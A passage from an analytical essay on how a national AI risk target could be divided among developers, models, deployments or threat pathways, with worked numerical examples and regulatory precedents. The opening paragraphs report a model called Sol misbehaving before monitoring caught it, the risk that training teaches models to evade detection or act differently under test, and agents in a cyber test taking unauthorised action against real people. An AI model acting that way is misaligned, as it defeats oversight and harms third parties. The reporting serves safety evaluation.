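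Neither rate is a yearly probability. To convert AISI's figure into one, a regulator would need to know how often real systems face a similar situation, how often their safeguards would stop the attack, and how often a successful attack would become a catastrophe. A model may also behave differently if it notices it is in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its test.

Low rates of bad behaviour are hard to interpret too. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it, because the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since training could have taught the model to avoid detection. Fewer flags could therefore mean that the risk had fallen or that the monitoring was missing the misbehaviour.

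### Why a clean record proves so little

Could a regulator avoid all these assumptions by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens? Suppose each task carries an independent probability $p$ of catastrophe, and a system completes $N$ tasks without one. The largest $p$ that this record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

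After 54,218 tasks without a catastrophe, $p$ could still be as high as 5.5 in 100,000. At ten million tasks a year, that would mean about 550 catastrophes a year. The same formula works for years. The regulator would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show from that record alone that the yearly probability was below one in 10,000.

Smaller events are more useful because there are more of them. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve the estimates. The regulator would still have to assume that catastrophes result from the same kinds of failure. AISI found information from past incidents valuable for designing its tests, but calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent open question.

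### An estimate a hundredfold wide

Any estimate put together this way will have a wide range. Suppose Larkfield has a share of 1 in 10,000 per year, and its estimated risk runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the true value is equally likely to fall in the lower tenfold band (up to 1 in 10,000) or the upper one, and is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Whether Larkfield complies then depends on which figure the regulator uses:

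| Figure used | Yearly risk | Compared with the share |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 1 in 100,000 | One-tenth |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | Equal |
| Mean | 2.15 in 10,000 | About twice |
| High end of the range | 1 in 1,000 | Ten times |

For a range from $a$ to $b$, the mean is

$$\frac{b-a}{\ln(b/a)} = \frac{0.00099}{4.605} \approx 0.000215.$$

The mean is the best figure for a risk target. If there is a 50% chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and a 50% chance that it is 1 in 100,000, the overall chance of a catastrophe this year is the average of the two, about 5 in 10,000. Means also add up correctly across units, which medians usually don't. For ten units like Larkfield, the medians would sum to 10 in 10,000, but the means would sum to 21.5 in 10,000. Adding the high-end estimates would give 100 in 10,000, which is too pessimistic unless the same mistake affects all ten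 estimates.

The mean depends mostly on the top of the range, where the evidence is thinnest. In this example, about 91% of the mean comes from values above the share. If Larkfield persuaded the regulator to lower the top of the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, the mean would fall to about 0.6 in 10,000, and Larkfield would comply without making anything safer.

### The reason to estimate low

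Larkfield could make that argument without lying. It employs most of the people who understand Alder, and each of them could pick the more convenient of two defensible assumptions. Koessler and colleagues point out that setting a limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company a stronger reason to find a low risk, and the uncertainty in the estimate makes a convenient answer look plausible.

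The temptation to underestimate risk grows with the amount of business a share covers. A low estimate could save one product if the share covers a deployment, or keep the whole company running if it covers a developer. If the target were divided by threat pathway, each company would have a reason to argue that most of the risk came from its competitors.

Few companies describe strong internal checks against this. Seven of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. A company may do more in practice than its framework promises, but outsiders cannot rely on that.

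Outside assessors are the most obvious remedy, but METR's work on Sol shows how much their value depends on the terms they work under. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to information about internal incidents. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator enforcing a share would have to choose the assessors itself and ensure that it saw their full findings.

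Outside testing can also add to the risk it is meant to measure. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The account covering a model's tests would have to include those run by outsiders.

Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a separate assessor. This would also help because small biases multiply. If one team lowered each of five probabilities by 30%, their product would be about a sixth of the unbiased figure, although no single step would look suspicious.

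Estimating each step separately and multiplying the results can understate the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have an 80% chance of passing each of two steps, while the other half always fail. An assessor looking at either step alone would correctly estimate an average chance of 40%, and multiplying the two estimates gives 16%. The true chance of passing both is 32%, because anyone who passes the first step must be skilled and so has an 80% chance of passing the second. The regulator should therefore ask each assessor to assume that the attacker has already completed the earlier steps.

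Their other reply is to let limits inform decisions without settling them. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, either of which could have the power to veto the project. It might instead have to run deeper tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. This suits Larkfield's case well, because an estimate that straddles the limit is a better reason for more testing than for an immediate ban. It also gives the company less reason to understate its estimate, since a high figure no longer stops a project automatically.

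But shares that only inform decisions can't guarantee that the combined risk stays within the target. If the regulator approved every doubtful case, the combined risk could far exceed the target without any company breaking a rule. Kasirzadeh proposes wide safety margins for the most dangerous systems, with the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator could combine the two ideas by giving Larkfield a few months to narrow the range of its risk estimate, during which it could not expand the riskiest uses of Alder. If the mean estimate was still above the share after that, Larkfield would have to reduce its risk.

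### Who has the data

Whichever unit is used, someone other than the company responsible for a share of the risk target may hold some of the evidence. For example, a customer might have the only complete logs of a system built on Alder.

| Unit | What someone can count | Who holds the data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Test scores, time horizons and capability levels | The developer, and any outside testers it admits | Who will use the model, for what, and how often |
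| Training run | Operations, chips, cost, and alerts during the run | The developer; the supplier of computing power can confirm the operations | A reliable link between the size of a run and its danger |
| Developer | Models, spending, security measures and reported incidents | The developer, with some figures in public filings | A common scale for adding different risks, and the danger from models working together |
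| Deployment | Users, permissions, hours of use and flagged actions | The company running the system, which may not be the developer | How often a flagged action would lead to a catastrophe, and flaws hidden in the model |
| Threat pathway | Past attacks, near misses, and results of trials with human users | Developers, intelligence agencies and likely targets, each with a part | The number of serious attempts per year, and pathways that nobody has listed |

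## How the choice of unit changes who must cut risk

Suppose a regulator knew exactly how much risk every developer posed. If the total were too high, the regulator would still have to decide who must cut risk. The answer can differ greatly depending on whether the target is divided by model, developer or another unit, even though each developer's risk is the same.

This example uses invented developers and numbers. Developers A, B and C have a combined risk of 240 in 100,000 a year, and the target is 120 in 100,000, so the total must fall by half. The risks are small and separate enough to add together. Below, one "point" means a yearly probability of one in 100,000.

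| | Yearly risk (points) | Models | Training runs | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 | 3 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| C | 80 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **240** | **10** | **6** | **100** |

Company A is large and has a wide range of products. Company B sells a lot of fairly safe tools. Company C has one powerful model, which it lets very few customers use.

### The same risk, divided four ways

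The simplest rule gives every unit an equal share of the target $T$. If developer $i$ has a risk of $r_i$ and owns $k_i$ of the $K$ units, it has to cut

$$c_i = r_i - T \times \frac{k_i}{K}.$$

A negative answer means that the developer may add risk.

| Unit | Equal share | A's cut | B's cut | C's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 120 ÷ 3 = 40 | 120 − 40 = **80** | 40 − 40 = **0** | 80 − 40 = **40** |
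| Model | 120 ÷ 10 = 12 | 120 − (6 × 12) = **48** | 40 − (3 × 12) = **4** | 80 − 12 = **68** |
| Training run | 120 ÷ 6 = 20 | 120 − (3 × 20) = **60** | 40 − (2 × 20) = **0** | 80 − 20 = **60** |
| Deployment | 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2 | 120 − (50 × 1.2) = **60** | 40 − (45 × 1.2) = **−14** | 80 − (5 × 1.2) = **74** |

C has to cut 40 points of risk if the regulator counts developers and 74 if the regulator counts deployments, because C has a third of the risk and is one of three developers but owns only a twentieth of the deployments. A does best when the regulator counts models, because it owns six of the ten. B would prefer to count deployments, because it could then add 14 points and the total would still be 120 after A and C made their cuts. Each company could find a respectable safety argument for the unit that suited it, so a regulator should expect the debate over units to be partly about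 money.

The table assumes that a developer can pool the shares of all its units. If every unit had to meet its own limit, an uneven spread of risk would matter too. Suppose one of A's models has a risk of 95 points and the other five have 5 each. A would have to cut the dangerous model by 83 points to reach that model's share of 12, compared with the total cut of 48 in the table, while the other five left 35 points of their allowance unused. The cut would fall on the right model, but A's extra reduction would take the total well below the target.

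### Pathways need a second rule

A threat pathway has no owner, so dividing the target by pathway doesn't by itself require anyone to cut risk. For example, the regulator could give biology, cyber and loss of control 40 points each, then tell every developer that contributes to a pathway's risk to cut its contribution by the same proportion.

| Points | Biology | Cyber | Loss of control | Total cut |
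|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current risk on the pathway | 90 | 60 | 90 | |
| Share of the target | 40 | 40 | 40 | |
| Proportion to cut | 50 ÷ 90 = 5/9 | 20 ÷ 60 = 1/3 | 50 ÷ 90 = 5/9 | |
| A | 5/9 of 20 = 11.1 | 1/3 of 40 = 13.3 | 5/9 of 60 = 33.3 | **57.8** |
| B | 5/9 of 10 = 5.6 | 1/3 of 10 = 3.3 | 5/9 of 20 = 11.1 | **20.0** |
| C | 5/9 of 60 = 33.3 | 1/3 of 10 = 3.3 | 5/9 of 10 = 5.6 | **42.2** |

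B now has to cut 20 points, although it had nothing to cut when the regulator counted developers, training runs or deployments. This is mostly because of the second rule. If the regulator instead split each pathway's 40 points equally among the three developers and allowed no swaps between pathways, B's cut would fall to about 7 points, while A's would rise from 58 to 80 and C's from 42 to about 47. A company would therefore learn very little about its own duties from an announcement that a country had divided its target by pathway.

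### Relabelling and splitting

A company can also gain by redrawing the boundaries between units. Suppose the unit is the model and A starts counting its six models as twelve, perhaps by giving updates and compressed versions their own names. There are now sixteen models, and each gets a share of 7.5 points. A's cut falls from 48 points to 30, while B's rises from 4 to 17.5 and C's from 68 to 72.5. The total still meets the target, so a regulator who looked only at the total would see nothing wrong. If B and C also doubled their numbers of models, the paperwork would double and all the cuts would return to their original sizes.

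If the unit is the developer, A can split into two equal companies with a risk of 60 points each. There are then four developers, so each one's share of the target is 30 points. A's two halves have to cut 30 points each, or 60 together, instead of the 80 A had to cut as one company. B now has to cut 10 points and C 50, though neither has done anything different.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect similar tricks to get around their spending threshold, since a developer could split its research budget among several companies to keep each one below it. They point out that the law already has remedies. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" and hold a company's owners liable for its obligations, and a bankruptcy court can combine the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat several firms as one employer, and banking rules include tests for common control. They think these methods would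 work especially well in AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that an evasive split would be obvious.

Under a common-control test, A would still count as one developer if it moved half its models into a subsidiary, but not if it sold half the business to new shareholders. Even an honest sale would shift just as much of the burden to B and C. A better rule would divide A's old share between the two halves, 20 points each, so they would still have to cut 80 points between them. Companies that merge should likewise keep their combined share. Otherwise, if B and C merged, there would be two developers with shares of 60 points each, and the merged company would have to cut 60 points, whereas B and C had to cut only 40 in total before the merger.

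Inheritance is also hard to apply in some cases. If a third of A's researchers leave to start a rival, the regulator has to decide whether to treat the rival as a split-off part of A or as a new developer.

### One factory or many machines

American air pollution law offers a tested precedent. Regulators, manufacturers and environmental groups argued for years about whether a "stationary source" of pollution was a whole plant or a single machine inside it.

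In 1977, Congress told states whose air was dirtier than national standards allowed to require permits for new or modified "major" sources, meaning those that emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. The permits required new equipment to achieve the lowest emission rate possible for its type. If the whole plant counted as the source, a factory could replace a boiler without a permit as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise significantly. People called this the "bubble" because it treated the plant as if it were under a single dome. If each machine counted as a source, the new boiler might need a permit even when the company had made a bigger reduction elsewhere in the plant.

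In August 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a dual definition that counted both the plant and the machine, so a significant increase from either required a permit. In October 1981, under a new administration, it switched to the plant alone. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the switch in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Gorsuch* (1982). It observed that the EPA had changed the unit "expressly to cut back substantially the coverage" of the permit programme.

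The appeals court was following its own earlier rulings, which had allowed the bubble in programmes to keep clean air clean but not in programmes to improve dirty air. In one of those rulings, *ASARCO, Inc., v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1978), the D.C. Circuit had rejected the bubble for standards for new equipment. The judges worried that a company could alter part of a plant without installing the best pollution controls, as long as the plant's total emissions stayed level.

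The U.S. Supreme Court ended the dispute in *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (1984). It ruled 6–0 that Congress had not settled the question and that the EPA's choice was reasonable. The justices did not decide which definition would clean the air faster. The EPA had argued that the dual definition discouraged companies from replacing old, dirty equipment. New York's environmental department had similarly said that inflexible rules made it cheaper to keep old machines than to replace them. The environmental groups replied that a new unit emitting more than 100 tons should face the same conditions whether it was built on an empty site or inside an existing plant.

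The larger unit eased the burden on companies because they could modify individual machines inside the bubble without a permit, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024). In its *Statement on the U.S. Supreme Court's Ruling of June 25th* (1984), the EPA welcomed the larger unit as a way to meet the law's requirements "more quickly and inexpensively".

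For AI, the developer is like the plant and the model is like the machine. Suppose A replaces a model that poses 20 points of risk with one that poses 15. If risk is counted by developer, A has made progress. But if the regulator judged every new model separately and made approval slow, A might keep running the more dangerous model. Equal shares per model would make this problem worse, because a developer that retired a model would also lose that model's share. If A retired an old model that posed no risk, nine models would remain with shares of 13.3 points each, and A's required cut would rise from 48 points to about 53.

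The appeals court's concern applies to AI too, but mainly because of the baseline. The bubble compared a plant with its own existing emissions, so a plant that had always polluted heavily could keep doing so. The same rule would let A stay at 120 points and leave the total at 240. The EPA recognised this problem. In 1979 it said the plantwide approach was appropriate only where a state had a plan strict enough to meet the air standards, and in 1981 it relied on other rules to keep pollution falling. Under a share of a fixed target, A has to get down to 40 points, however freely it moves risk among its own models.

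The EPA had also noticed that small units encourage splitting. In 1979 it discussed reviewing only individual machines but didn't favour the idea, partly because small machines would escape review even inside a major plant. Its 1981 definition of a plant required the polluting activities to belong to the same industrial grouping, be on the same or adjoining land, and be under common control. An AI regulator could copy the control requirement. The land requirement has no obvious equivalent because a developer can run its models anywhere, but a shared base model might be a reasonable substitute.

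Lawmakers who want a particular unit should put it in the statute. Since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts cannot accept an agency's reading of a law simply because the law is ambiguous. The ruling on air pollution still stands, according to a passage of the opinion quoted by National Review. But an American AI agency that tried to switch from models to developers after an election, as the EPA switched units in 1981, could no longer defend the change just by pointing to vague wording in the law.

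### Reactors, sites and modules

In contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose the smaller unit for its safety goals. According to its *Regulatory Background on Multiunit Risk*, the NRC originally proposed goals for each site in the early 1980s. Commenters objected that a reactor that shared a site would face tighter requirements than a reactor on its own. The NRC didn't want to be biased against sites with several reactors, so it applied the goals to each reactor instead.

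This was fair to the operators, but people living near a site are exposed to the risk from all its reactors. The change also gave regulators no reason to push for estimates of a whole site's risk, even though 35 American sites had two or three working reactors. An AI regulator who chose a small unit could similarly end up with careful estimates for hundreds of deployments and none for the companies responsible for them.

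The question came up again with modular reactors, which companies build as sets of small units. The *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing* (2005), from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, considered a design that came in packages of eight modules and a possible limit of one in 100,000 a year on the chance of severe core damage. Some committee members wanted the limit to cover the whole package, because the modules could affect one another. Others wanted it to cover each module, partly because a small reactor has less radioactive material to release.

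If each module had its own limit, a package of eight could have a yearly risk of up to 8 in 100,000, though an accident in one small module might do less harm. The possibility of less harm would be a poor reason to give A's twelve relabelled models separate limits, since giving a model a second name doesn't limit the damage it could do.

### Equal shares and weighted shares

So far, every unit has had an equal share of the target, but the regulator could give some units larger shares than others. Koessler and colleagues observe that risk limits draw mainly on the ethical principle of utility, which concerns total harms and benefits, but that regulators can also design the limits to account for fairness. One way to do this is to consider fairness when dividing the target.

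Suppose developers A, B and C have yearly revenues of $50 billion, $40 billion and $10 billion, and an independent panel credits A with 30% of the public benefit from AI, B with 50% and C with 20%.

| Basis for each developer's share | Shares of A, B and C | A's cut | B's cut | C's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40, 40, 40 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Current risk | 60, 20, 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Revenue | 60, 48, 12 | 60 | None (may add 8) | 68 |
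| Public benefit | 36, 60, 24 | 84 | None (may add 20) | 56 |

The argument for equal shares is that no company has a better claim than another to put the public in danger. A company doesn't get a larger risk allowance because it was more dangerous in the past. But equal shares ignore size, so a company that serves a billion people gets the same allowance as one that serves a thousand.

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which the creditors of a bankrupt firm claim more money than it has left. In the AI example, the target is the money and each developer's current risk is its claim. One argument from that literature favours dividing the money equally when it is no larger than the smallest claim, because any part of a claim above the total available is irrelevant. If the AI target were 30 points, each of the three developers would exceed it alone, so C being twice as dangerous as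 B would be a weak reason to give C twice as much of the target.

Dividing by current risk requires everyone to cut risk by the same proportion and takes into account investments that companies made when no limit existed. It also makes the choice of unit much less important, because every model, run or deployment gets a limit of half its current risk. A has to cut 60 points, B 20 and C 40, whichever of these units the regulator chooses. The cuts are also the same for pathways if the regulator sets pathway limits in proportion to current risk (45, 30 and 45 points) and then divides each limit in the same way.

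Splitting doesn't help either. If $R$ is the total current risk and a developer with risk $r$ splits into parts with risks $r'$ and $r''$, then

$$T \times \frac{r'}{R} + T \times \frac{r''}{R} = T \times \frac{r}{R}.$$

M. Angeles de Frutos (1999) proved in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* that this proportional rule is the only one that always prevents creditors from gaining by splitting or merging their claims. She illustrates the problem with a rule from the Talmud. Four creditors claim 100, 200, 300 and 400 from a firm with 400 left, and the rule gives the largest creditor 125. If that creditor splits its claim into two claims of 200, it receives 87.5 for each, or 175 in total. De Frutos notes that a bank could do this by transferring part of its claim to a subsidiary.

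Other rules reward merging. If all three AI developers had to cut 40 points each, B would have to eliminate its risk completely. B and C would cut 80 points between them, but if they merged, the two remaining companies would cut 60 each, so B and C would cut 20 points less. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2003) extend this kind of analysis to other problems, including cost sharing, which is closer to dividing up the cuts.

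The proof does not cover firms that also owe money to one another. *On manipulability in financial systems* describes a result by Csóka and Herings (2021) that, under some basic conditions, no rule for such firms is safe from manipulation, including the proportional one. This is because a firm could create a new entity to take on all its debts while keeping what others owe it. An AI developer might similarly put its most dangerous work in a company with no money to pay a fine, which is another reason to make the parent company answer for the whole group.

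A more basic objection to using current risk is that it gives riskier companies larger shares. Suppose B had a risk of 80 points last year and voluntarily halved it. If it hadn't, the total would now be 280 and B's share would be about 34 points instead of 20. Companies that expected a target would therefore have a reason to postpone safety work until the regulator had measured their risk. The regulator could use estimates for a year before anyone had proposed the target, but those would be old and uncertain. Companies would also want a high estimate for that year and low ones afterwards. If A could persuade the regulator that its past risk was 160 points when it was really 120, its share would rise from 60 points to about 69.

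Revenue is easier to check, and it roughly indicates how much people value a company's products. But it gives nothing for a free medical tool or for research that hasn't yet made money, and it favours companies that are already large. It can also count the same product twice. Suppose A splits into a laboratory and an app company, and the laboratory charges the app company $20 billion a year for its models. The two companies now report $70 billion between them, and their combined share rises from A's original 60 points to 70, even though they have no new customers. To prevent this, a regulator would have to exclude sales within a group, which would be harder after a real break-up.

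Dividing the target by benefit has the best justification in principle, because the benefits of AI are the reason for accepting any of its risks. Koessler and colleagues argue that anyone setting an acceptable level of risk has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safety measures should count, and allow for uncertainty about all of these. The panel would have to do this for each company, and compare the benefits of a new medicine with those of a better coding tool. Each percentage point of credited benefit would be worth 1.2 points of risk, so developers might put more effort into persuading the panel than into making their systems safer.

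Fairness matters for the people at risk as well as for developers. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits on the risk to people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator could likewise give a smaller share of the allowed risk to a threat pathway that would mainly harm people who had little protection and got little benefit from the technology.

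The regulator could also let developers buy shares from one another. Suppose the unit is the model, and removing a point of risk costs C $30 million but costs A only $10 million. C could pay A $20 million a point to take over 20 points of its cuts. Each would gain $200 million, and the final cuts would be 68 points for A, 4 for B and 48 for C. The choice of unit would then affect who pays for the cuts more than who makes them. Trading is efficient if the risk estimates are good, but with today's estimates, C might pay for a reduction that never happened.

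### When a newcomer arrives

Suppose A, B and C have made their cuts and the total is 120. A fourth developer, D, enters with a risk of 30 points, one model, one training run and ten deployments. With equal shares, A, B and C have to cut further to keep the total at 120.

| Unit | Share per unit before and after | D's allowance | A loses | B loses | C loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 40 → 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
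| Model | 12 → 10.9 | 10.9 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Training run | 20 → 17.1 | 17.1 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Deployment | 1.2 → 1.09 | 10.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 0.5 |

D fits exactly within its allowance if the unit is the developer, but it must cut its risk by almost two-thirds before it can start if the unit is the model or the deployment. The smaller units therefore tend to protect established companies with long product lists, which is a disadvantage for a regulator who wants competition. Dividing by pathway gives D no allowance until the second rule applies, and a rule based on a past year's risk would give it none at all.

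Per-unit ceilings would spare the existing companies these cuts, but the total would grow. With a ceiling of 40 points for each developer, the total would rise to 150 points at once, and to 160 if D grew to its ceiling. With a ceiling of 12 points for each model, D's arrival would take the total to as much as 132, and every later model could add another 12. This growth is a serious weakness if the number of large models increases as quickly as many expect.

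Dividing a fixed total into shares keeps the public's risk level the same, but A may reasonably resent having to cut 10 points because someone else started a company. A would also have a reason to lobby against newcomers. The 1977 air pollution law dealt with this problem by letting a new plant in a dirty area get a permit if reductions elsewhere in the region offset its emissions, or if its emissions fitted within a growth allowance the state had set aside.

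An AI regulator could do the same. If it reserved 30 points for growth at the start, A, B and C would have shares of 30 each, and D could enter without reducing them. But A, B and C would have to make deeper cuts earlier, even if no newcomer arrived. Without a reserve, D could pay other developers to remove 30 points, but only a well-funded company could afford this. The air pollution law also required a company seeking a permit to show that its other major plants in the state were complying. A similar rule would stop a developer from using a new subsidiary to expand while its older products were over their limit.

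The nuclear advisers also disagreed about new reactors. The NRC's staff proposed to limit the combined risk from new reactors at a site while ignoring the old ones, even if the old ones already exceeded the NRC's safety goals. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected that a site already exceeding the goals should not get a new reactor, but it would have required no changes at existing sites where nobody wanted to build. Two members, Dana Powers and John Sieber, dissented because the committee's position would accept any number of old reactors on a site but forbid adding a newer and safer one.

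Their objection is even stronger for AI, because customers can switch products quickly. If D's system added 5 points of risk but drew enough users from A to cut A's risk by 15, total risk would fall by 10. Refusing D entry because the target was already fully allocated would keep those users on the more dangerous product. The regulator should therefore estimate how D's entry would change total risk, and reduce A's share as its users leave so that A cannot replace the lost risk with new risk.
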